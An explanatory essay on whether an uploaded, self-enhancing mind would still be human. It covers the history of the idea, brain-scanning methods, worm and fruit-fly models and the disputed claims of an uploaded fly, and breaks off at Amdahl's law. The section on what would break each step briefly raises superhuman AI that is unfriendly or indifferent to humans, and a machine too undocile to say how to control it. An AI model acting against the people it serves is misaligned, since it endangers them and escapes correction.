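# Mind uploading and self-enhancement: would an enhanced upload still be human?

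## The claim and the steps it depends on

Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer, where it would carry on as software, called an upload. No one has uploaded a human being, or even a mouse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Philosophers and roboticists have argued about uploading for decades, and it now appears in forecasts about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI would probably compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, and named uploads among the things that might follow. He thought they might someday help people transcend their physical limits, but found the risks "disquieting".

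A longer version of that forecast does not stop at the copy. The uploaded person edits their own mind, gets cleverer, uses the gain to find the next improvement, and keeps going until it is unclear whether the result is a human mind or an artificial one (a mind that engineers built or trained, and did not copy from a particular person's brain). Written out, the claim has five steps:

1. People build AI that is far more capable than they are and whose goals are good for people.
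2. If they do, that AI makes science much faster.
3. If science gets fast enough, someone builds a working emulation of a particular human brain.
4. If that emulation runs, the emulated person improves their own mind again and again, each improvement making the next easier to find. This is recursive self-enhancement.
5. If the cycle goes on long enough, it produces a mind that is hard to class as human or artificial.

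Someone can think each step is likely and still expect that they won't all happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a four in five chance once the one before it has happened. The chance of all five happening is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

### What a copy would have to copy

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. It passes signals on at synapses, the junctions between neurons, mostly by releasing chemicals. The connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which. A brain learns and remembers through plasticity, which is change in its neurons and their connections. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. A connectome is therefore an incomplete snapshot of something that keeps changing. The strength of a synapse and the readiness of a neuron to fire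 depend on molecules that, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, the usual electron microscope images barely record. A copy with perfect wiring but no plasticity could not form lasting new memories. So far, complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly.

People often confuse simulation with emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's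 brain. An emulation would either find the memory trace or report that there was none. An emulation can still be inaccurate, so how closely it matches the original has to be measured separately. The chain of steps requires an emulation because there is little point in asking whether a simulation like the diary model would still be human after enhancement.

The other distinction is between being exactly alike and being one and the same thing, which philosophers call numerical identity. Two new copies of the same paperback may match on every page, but if you leave one on a train, you have lost only that one. A paperback you bought twenty years ago, now yellowed and full of notes, is still the same book, though it looks nothing like it did in the shop. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes the point with a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. If someone kills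 you and spares the twin, you still die. An upload might therefore be a perfect likeness of you without being you, and an enhanced upload might still be you after it has stopped being much like you.

### Three ways to upload

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from the 2010 article, describes three forms that the procedure could take.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load this data into a computer model that also includes an accurate account of how neurons behave. Many people expect this form of uploading to become feasible first. It is also the closest to current laboratory work on animals, in which researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them. These sections show the brain's structure but not its neural activity,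 which has to be recorded from a living brain.

Gradual uploading replaces the neurons one at a time. In the most discussed version, a microscopic device attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour and connections, and then takes its place, perhaps passing the processing by radio to an external computer. This is repeated until no biological neurons remain, though there was never a moment at which the person stopped and the copy started. The original brain is still destroyed, as in the slicing method, but more slowly.

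Nondestructive uploading scans the brain from outside and leaves the original alive. It would need something like today's functional magnetic resonance imaging, but fine enough to follow individual neurons and synapses. In 2010 Chalmers did not expect such technology soon, and current methods that work from outside the skull still cannot distinguish single neurons. As a thought experiment it is the most awkward of the three, because afterwards two individuals both remember going in for the scan.

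### Where the idea came from

The idea that a mind could design a better version of itself is older than its application to uploads. In Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a human baby and then of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was constructed, and asking it to design a better one. He predicted that this would lead to "an explosive development in science", with medicine making giant strides every month, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. His 1965 paper gave the argument its famous form: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities will design still better machines, and people need never invent anything again. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk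 & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism back to a 1959 paper by Good. Good's version doesn't involve uploading, and human scientists "take a back seat" to the machines.

*Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, proposed that people join the machines rather than take second place to them. "After Life" (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the procedure. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that models that layer, and gives the patient a button for switching between the tissue and the program. Once the patient can feel no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes one layer deeper, until the skull is empty. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the vision horrific. The patient's later changes matter more to the argument. They speed themselves up a thousandfold, get bored, and edit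 their program to relieve the boredom. Their thoughts then grow so involved that they need more short-term memory. Later they trade memories and skills with other uploads, until most of what they remember happened to somebody else. Moravec concluded that life, death and identity would "lose their present meaning".

The condition that the machines be benevolent comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky; Moravec did not require it. In April 2001 Yudkowsky circulated a draft called "Friendly AI", which he announced in a mailing-list post, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The full version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), uses the term for AI that makes real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The definition deliberately covers AI far beyond human level, and Yudkowsky lists "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons to expect such AI. Near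 the end, the book sketches an early form of the whole chain, in which a friendly AI develops nanotechnology and then offers everyone alive a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on "Old Earth". Yudkowsky added that all this might be as wrong as the best guesses of a thousand years ago.

Chalmers brought these ideas into academic philosophy. He argued that in a world with superhuman machines, humanity has four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. Isolation means living apart from the machines, which Chalmers compared to cutting oneself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority means living among them as lesser beings, which may not be workable if they run enormously faster than people do. Integration means becoming superintelligent too, which requires being at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human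 is above a mouse. Chalmers thought people could do this by enhancing the brain, or by emulating it and then enhancing the emulation. In the long run, both routes probably mean leaving biology behind entirely, because neurons could not keep up. Chalmers also noted that the machines might help if their designers had made them value human enhancement. This possibility links friendly AI, at the start of the chain, to self-enhancement, near its end.

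The earlier steps did not explain why any of this should happen soon. Holden Karnofsky addressed that question in 2021 in two Cold Takes blog posts, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* and *Digital People FAQ*. Karnofsky's "digital people" are, in the central case, detailed computer versions of specific humans, which could run fast and copy themselves. He saw no good way to forecast when neuroscience alone would make them possible, and thought it was nowhere near doing so. His argument for expecting them within decades was that something else, mainly advanced AI, could come first and dramatically speed up all kinds of research.

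Digital people are a wider category than uploads. Karnofsky allows for some that weren't copied from a brain, and he introduces the idea with a video-game footballer whom designers make more and more lifelike until he behaves exactly as the real player would. Taken literally, that is a simulation rather than an emulation, so a world could fill up with digital people even if nobody had been uploaded.

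### What would break each step

The first step fails most obviously if the AI is capable but not friendly. Good's line about the last invention applies only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it, a condition that many quotations omit but Gizmodo keeps. Even an AI that isn't hostile could be dangerous. Chalmers's example is a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about whether humans exist, in which case science might advance rapidly with no one left to scan. A later definition from the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's book, also requires the AI's benevolent motivations to stay stable while it improves itself. Capable AI may also never arrive, or not be put to this use, because of what Chalmers calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. These could halt any of the later steps too.

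Failure of the first step would not rule out uploads. Chalmers treats brain emulation as one way human-level AI might first come about, in which case emulation would come before the powerful AI instead of after it. He sees some safety in this route, since such a mind would start with roughly human values.

Faster thinking speeds up science only where slow thinking limits progress. In a note added to Good's 1962 essay, the editor warned that some problems might be so intractable that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the concern applies to any field that has to wait for experiments.

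Emulation could fail because the brain does something that no computer program can reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that do not follow any algorithm. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build devices that exploit the same processes. That may keep artificial intelligence possible in general, but it helps less here because the later steps assume a mind in software that its owner can copy and edit. Another kind of failure seems to me more likely to go unnoticed. The recordings of the brain might never hold enough detail, and the project would end with a good simulation that everyone calls an emulation.

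Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and signalling peptides among the things that might matter, and treat the question as one that only experiments can settle. Even if an emulation were faithful, it would still be an open question whether it is conscious and whether it is the person whose brain was scanned. If the answer to either were no, the software could still run and improve itself, but the last step would then be about a mind that began as a likeness of somebody rather than as that person.

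Self-enhancement could stall because copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. An upload might run well without knowing which of its connections to alter. Speed alone does not solve this. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and a mind that runs a thousand times faster has more time to think without being better at it. The cycle of self-enhancement also requires each gain to make the next one easier to find, but improvements might get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

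The last step fails if the classification is easy. For anyone who holds that a human being is a living organism of a certain species, the upload stopped being human at the scan, and later enhancement doesn't make the case harder. If the cycle stops after a few modest gains, the result is a quick-witted person with an excellent memory, and most people who accept uploads as human would still accept this one. The case is hard only if the upload has changed a great deal and still has an unbroken line back to somebody's brain. Moravec's memory-traders are harder still, because it is no longer clear how many minds there are to classify.

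## Scanning a brain and making the scan run

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, they thought progress towards emulating a brain would be easier to measure than progress towards artificial intelligence. Emulation would be very hard, but the goal was well defined and steady improvement of existing technology might be enough to reach it, whereas nobody could say how far off success in AI was. AI has since advanced a great deal without any such measure. Brain scanning has also improved enormously, but nobody has completely emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

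### From tissue to wiring diagram

Destructive scanning begins with a chemical fixative, which stops decay and holds the brain's structure in place. Any recordings of neural activity have to be made before the fixative is applied.

Technicians can make the synapses visible in two main ways. In electron microscopy, they stain the tissue with heavy metals, slice it and photograph every slice. Each pixel covers about 10 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest branches of a neuron. But the images are grey and contain little molecular information.

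Expansion microscopy makes the tissue bigger instead. Technicians soak it in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which can swell it to twenty times its original size. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart, but after a twentyfold expansion, details that were 10 nanometres apart are 200 apart. Zanichelli and colleagues put the resolution achieved so far at about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex. The larger gain is that fluorescent labels, which stick to particular proteins, can show some of what a synapse is made of as well as where it is. Still, nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes.

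Software then follows each neuron from image to image. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors, a step called proofreading. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has far more branches. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. Proofreading them all at 40 hours each would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million people working full time for a year. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes would take about five years and cost $200–300 million, and that proofreading would add $7–21 billion.

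Two recent inventions are meant to remove most of that work. PATHFINDER, from Google Research, is a program trained on thousands of neurons that people have already checked. It rejects proposed joins that don't look like real neurons, and cuts the human labour by a factor of about 80. By the arithmetic above, a mouse would still need 17,500 person-years. E11 Bio, a non-profit, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up in expanded tissue as a colour code, so software can match fragments of the same cell. With these tools and expansion microscopy, Schons thinks a mouse connectome could take five years and cost $100 million, though later in the same essay Schons estimates "low hundreds of millions" for the first one. Nobody has mapped a whole mammal's brain by either method, so the cost advantage of expansion microscopy is still a forecast.

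Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. But both figures are for small animals with small neurons. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. To produce a connectome for a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

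The finished map would be far smaller than the pictures. For a human brain with 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, the map could use 100 bits per synapse. Recording which neuron the synapse leads to would take 37 bits, enough to pick one out of 86 billion, and the other 63 could describe the synapse's strength, type and delay. The total is 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes (2 × 10¹⁵ bytes), which would fit on about a hundred large hard drives.

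The raw images are about a million times bigger. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points, and a human brain has more than a million cubic millimetres. At two bytes per point, this comes to the 2–2.8 × 10²¹ bytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a whole human brain. Software could trace the neurons and discard the images as it went, but then nobody could go back to them if a detail the software ignored turned out to matter. The 2-petabyte figure also assumes that 100 bits per synapse is enough, which no one has shown.

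### From wiring diagram to running model

A connectome can't be run as a simulation until each neuron has an equation for how it responds to input. The simplest equation in common use describes a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has a single voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back towards a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. All these equations contain adjustable numbers, and a detailed model of one neuron can have millions of them.

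Researchers set the numbers by comparing the model with recordings from living neurons, but such recordings are scarce. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while catching every pulse. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for minutes. In mice they cover about a million neurons, or a little over 1%. Technicians can spend years on a piece of fixed tissue but not on a living brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to keep mapping structure well ahead of recording activity. For a mouse or a human, researchers would then have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape and molecules, which nobody can do reliably yet.

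Finally, the model needs a body, which may be virtual. The body turns the firing of motor neurons into movement, and the movement changes the signals the senses send back to the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a baseline that a model should meet to count as an emulation at all, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". They grade models on seven dimensions. At the emulation end of the scale are:

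- a complete connectome with verified synapses
- neurons throughout the body, not just in one circuit
- many cell types, possibly including non-neuronal ones
- full plasticity, with connections that grow and disappear
- neurons divided into compartments
- several interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how neurons respond to each other
- time steps of microseconds or less

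Schons, who led that report, has a shorter list of essentials: the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, realistic neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all of them.

### Worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest case. It is a millimetre long, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. They assembled that map from several worms, but later work found that as many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

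OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls. Signals in its main implementation ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm could not react to what it touched. BAAIWorm (2024) added signals in the other direction. Its builders modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, checked five of them against electrical recordings from real cells, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings of living worms. The virtual worm's only behaviour is to zigzag realistically towards a chemical attractant, and it crawls badly if its synapses are removed.

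One reason for the slow progress is that a crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of which neuron is which. The wiring is also a poor guide to what the neurons do. In 2023 researchers used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head one after another and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes one would not expect from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with.

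### The fruit fly

The best results so far come from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons using FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. All the neurons are identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. Each has a voltage v and an input g, which change over time like this:

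dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires at −45. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. When a neuron fires, the input g of every neuron it connects to jumps by the number of synapses between them multiplied by a constant, upwards if the firing neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. That constant, the effect of a single synapse, is the only number the team fitted. The rest came from earlier research on flies and from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

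The main test was feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second, MN9 fired in every run. The result depended on the fly's actual wiring, since MN9 fired in only one run out of 100 after the team shuffled the connection strengths at random.

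Next they activated 106 types of neuron in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, and was right about 91 of them. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But only 14 of the types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment. That is still impressive for a model this crude, and some of the successes were new discoveries. For example, biologists had thought that a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments on flies confirmed it.

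The model's failures show what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, probably by quietening another neuron that suppresses the response. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to quieten. Another type, Usnea, seems to act through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model doesn't include.

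In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, gave this brain model a virtual body. A video showed the virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating, and the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system built from published models of a fly's brain, visual system and body. Events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and passes the commands to controllers that can already produce fly-like movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the loop starts again.

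A real fly has over 1,000 of these command neurons. The team used a few and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect movement. Eon describes activity in the visual system as "decorative", with little influence on what the simulated fly does. The simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Andregg said the virtual fly had reached 91% behavioural accuracy, according to torre.news' *Scientists complete first-ever ‘virtual brain upload’*. ForkLog reported 95%, but attributed it to the 2024 brain model. Eon Systems' technical account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly. Both numbers match results from Shiu and colleagues, whose model made 164 predictions, 91% of which held, and scored 95% on the 106 cell types. If the numbers come from there, they measure how well a brain model without a body predicted the effects of activating or silencing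 particular neurons, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

The ready-made controllers also make the video hard to interpret. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. Brunton's team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the hybrid walked like a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks a random network might have produced the same result. Shiu partly agreed, and told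 the magazine that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The 2024 brain model passed its shuffling test, but Eon had published no such test for the embodied version.

### Why no one has uploaded a fly

Eon's fly also lacked a nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands into leg movements. A newer connectome, released in 2026 by the Janelia research campus, includes one. It covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, about 166,700 neurons. Its release prompted many amateur experiments, and people posted videos of the fly's brain playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber.

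Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the source code where it was available and found that most of the demonstrations did not run from sensation through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track, failed on others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible artificial network on top of the connectome did the learning, or the training changed the connectome itself, so the fly's own wiring was irrelevant. Mineault was pleased that people were having fun with the demonstrations, but said plainly that nobody had uploaded a fly.

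The connectome supplies only some of the numbers that a simulation needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal crosses it, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other studies, or fit them until the model's behaviour looks right. Fitting is risky because a flexible enough model can look right for the wrong reasons, as Brunton's hybrid did.

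Mineault also mentions that flies' brains are very alike and that much of what flies do follows from their wiring, whereas learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex. The fly results are therefore mostly about feeding and grooming circuits that nearly every fly shares. Any extrapolation to human uploads should be cautious, because the important part of a human upload is what differs between one person and the next.

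### Mice and people

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The US National Institutes of Health is funding an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be ready to scan a whole one by 2033. The largest human sample mapped this way is also about a cubic millimetre. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in it and had fully proofread 104 of them.

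Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. But the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so the model contained almost nothing from that person's brain beyond a coarse outline.

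A project on larval zebrafish is a better guide to what is coming. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed various tasks, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Such matched datasets are rare and expensive, and this one has cost more than $10 million. Schons expects the first emulations of larger brains to combine data from many individuals, because no single one will supply enough. These emulations might suit medical research very well, but they would be generic brains without any particular individual's memories or personality, so they would not be uploads of anyone.

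### What a wiring diagram cannot show

Better microscopes may eventually reveal the strength of synapses and the properties of cells. Plasticity will still be missing from any single scan.

When a taste of sugar ends in Shiu and colleagues' model, each neuron's input g shrinks by almost two-thirds every 5 milliseconds, and its voltage drifts back to rest within a fraction of a second. Nothing in the equations can change the strengths of the connections, so the network returns to exactly the state it was in before. Any later taste of sugar therefore has the same effect as the first.

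A network with fixed connections can hold information for a while if a loop of neurons keeps a signal going, much as people repeat a phone number to themselves until they have dialled it. Long-term memory doesn't depend on such activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out in *What are memories made of?* that patients keep their old memories through surgery in which deep cooling silences the brain's electrical activity. Those memories must therefore consist of lasting physical changes, so a model that allows no such changes can't form new long-term memories. A human upload with fixed connections might remember its childhood, if the scan had captured the right details, but it would lose each conversation as soon as the activity faded and so could hardly improve itself.

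To add plasticity, modellers give each synapse a rule for how its strength changes. One common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. But the wiring alone does not show which rule a synapse follows or how quickly it changes. To find out, researchers have to watch synapses change in living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data of this kind even for larval zebrafish, which are transparent and comparatively easy to record. A slightly wrong rule could do more damage than no rule, because if an upload's synapses changed a little too readily, new experiences might gradually overwrite the memories that the scan had preserved.

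It is also not certain that synapses alone store long-term memories. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses, but considered the evidence inconclusive.

### Mandelbaum's objection

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that these omissions undermine the main reason for pursuing emulation. He describes the attraction as being able to copy a mind without understanding it. That only works if engineers can copy the brain only at a fairly coarse level, such as its wiring, and trust that this will reproduce everything psychological.

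Mandelbaum thinks that copying a brain's wiring wouldn't be enough to copy the person. Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons fire and can switch entire circuits on or off. In the worm, they act on every neuron and every synapse. A drug can make a person sleepy, excited or prone to hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. So two brains with identical wiring could be in very different psychological states, and a copy of the wiring would leave out traits like energy or calm that people regard as central to who they are. It might also leave out motivation. Mandelbaum suspects that wanting something involves feeling a certain way. An upload that felt nothing might then want nothing and do nothing, and its makers would not know how to fix it because they had copied a system they didn't understand.

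Mandelbaum thinks two positions would fit this evidence. One is that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, which software can't supply. The other is a version of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, not on what they are made of. In this version, the parts that matter are smaller than neurons. Software could still copy them in principle, but engineers would have far more to scan and understand. If they had to go down to individual molecules, Mandelbaum thinks the project would be unworkable for a very long time.

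This is a good argument against relying on the connectome alone, but a weaker one against current plans, which already include neuromodulators. A model could also include more than a wiring diagram without including every molecule. A functionalist can reply that the important facts about dopamine may be its level in each region and which cells have receptors for it. A model could represent those with a modest set of numbers. The example of drugs even supports this reply, because people who wake from an anaesthetic still have their memories and character. An upload could therefore perhaps start from ordinary levels of these chemicals rather than the exact levels at the moment of the scan.

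Mandelbaum's point about effort is harder to answer. The worm alone has over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings between them and their receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes any of these neuropeptides or pairings.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how much a preserved brain might retain. In the second half of 2024, 312 people responded, 33 of them specialists in the physical basis of memory and the rest from a conference on computational neuroscience. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of finer molecular detail. Yet a majority thought that reading a memory out of a scan would, in at least some instances, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules.

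The respondents then imagined a laboratory animal's brain preserved perfectly with a fixative followed by cold storage. Their median estimate of the chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%. The answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few respondents seem to have held a view close to the median. The median estimate of the chance that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40%, assuming general knowledge of how the species' neurons work. It rose to 62% with detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells. Nobody can yet make such recordings across a whole mammalian brain, and they cannot be made for people who are already dead.

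Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, so the sample may not be typical, although the invitation mentioned only memory, not emulation. The specialists were less hopeful about decoding memories, with a median of 30% against 50% for the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. The median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125.

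## What powerful AI would speed up, and what it would not

Some people expect AI to greatly shorten the hundred-year wait that the median neuroscientist predicted. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed in 2024 that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology, including neuroscience, into 5 to 10 years. Together, the two estimates would put uploads about a decade after such AI arrives, though Amodei expected uploading to take longer. The neuroscientists may also have already allowed for help from AI, in which case combining the estimates counts that help twice.

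Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct a laboratory, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what research needs besides intelligence. More intelligence does little for a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Any forecast of the speedup therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting.

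### Work that AI can compress

PATHFINDER, Google's AI program for proofreading maps of neurons, already makes about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software when tracing axons, the long output fibres of neurons. If its roughly 80-fold saving in labour held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7–21 billion for proofreading would fall to roughly $90–260 million.

Zanichelli and colleagues are less optimistic, suggesting that the cost of proofreading the axon of one pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, could fall to about $80. At that price, proofreading 70 million neurons would cost $5.6 billion. Most mouse neurons are smaller and should cost less, but the gap between the two totals shows how rough these projections are.

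*Probe-EM* (July 2026) estimates that proofreading a single fly brain takes tens of person-years. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, still call proofreading the step that limits the whole field's speed. They have collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue to train software. As the software improves, people have fewer corrections to make. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system trained on such decisions, and some of its joins were added to an invertebrate reconstruction automatically. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could also proofread, which would allow AI agents to take over the job.

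*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026), however, uses a test set with 22,094 cases of wrongly fused neurons from mice and only 60 from humans. A program could do very well overall and still be bad at spotting fused neurons in a human brain.

AI should also help design experiments. Amodei argues that progress in biology is often limited by a lack of ideas rather than a lack of results. His best evidence is CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s as part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries, which he says include expansion microscopy, at least ten times as frequent. Fitting the adjustable numbers in neuron models is also mostly computing, and an AI could try far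 more variants than people have the patience for, though it would still need recordings to fit the models to.

It is less clear how much powerful AI would speed up molecular simulation. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse, instead of measuring real ones, might fill the biggest gap in current models, which is the rules by which synapses change. A recent simulation took about 2,400 hours on a single processor core to cover ten seconds of activity among about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, a tiny bump where a neuron receives a signal. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many more kinds of molecule. With current methods, simulating one measurement of how a synapse changes costs perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making it on a living cell. An AI might find a far cheaper way to run the simulation, but it can't make measurements on living cells cheaper to a similar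 degree.

### Work that takes physical time

Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. To learn how a neuron changes, researchers stimulate it, wait, fix it chemically and read out its molecules. Fixing kills the cell, so researchers can measure each cell at only one moment. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. No one knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, because no one has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

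The scan itself is slow because the tissue takes days to prepare. For expansion microscopy, technicians would cut a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of roughly one cubic millimetre each. Each block would spend four or five days soaking, swelling and taking up stain. Many blocks can soak at once, but that doesn't shorten the time each one needs.

Then someone has to photograph them. The most advanced expansion method that labels everything in the tissue took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Faster microscopes exist, and if engineers could make them sharp enough, the figure might fall to 16,000 years. A one-year scan would then need 16,000 microscopes, with $1–2 billion worth of parts, and the labour of one or two thousand people. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research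 microscopes a year. Buying more microscopes would shorten the imaging, but the chemistry would still take at least a few weeks, however much money was spent.

Before scanning a person, researchers would want to scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's. If the scan missed an important molecule, they would have to start again with another mouse. Long-term memory would be especially slow to test. Even if a fast emulation could live through six months in a few weeks, researchers would still have to wait six months for the comparison mice.

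### How much time AI could save

A short formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives the new length of a project when only part of it gets faster:

T' = T[(1 − p) + p/s]

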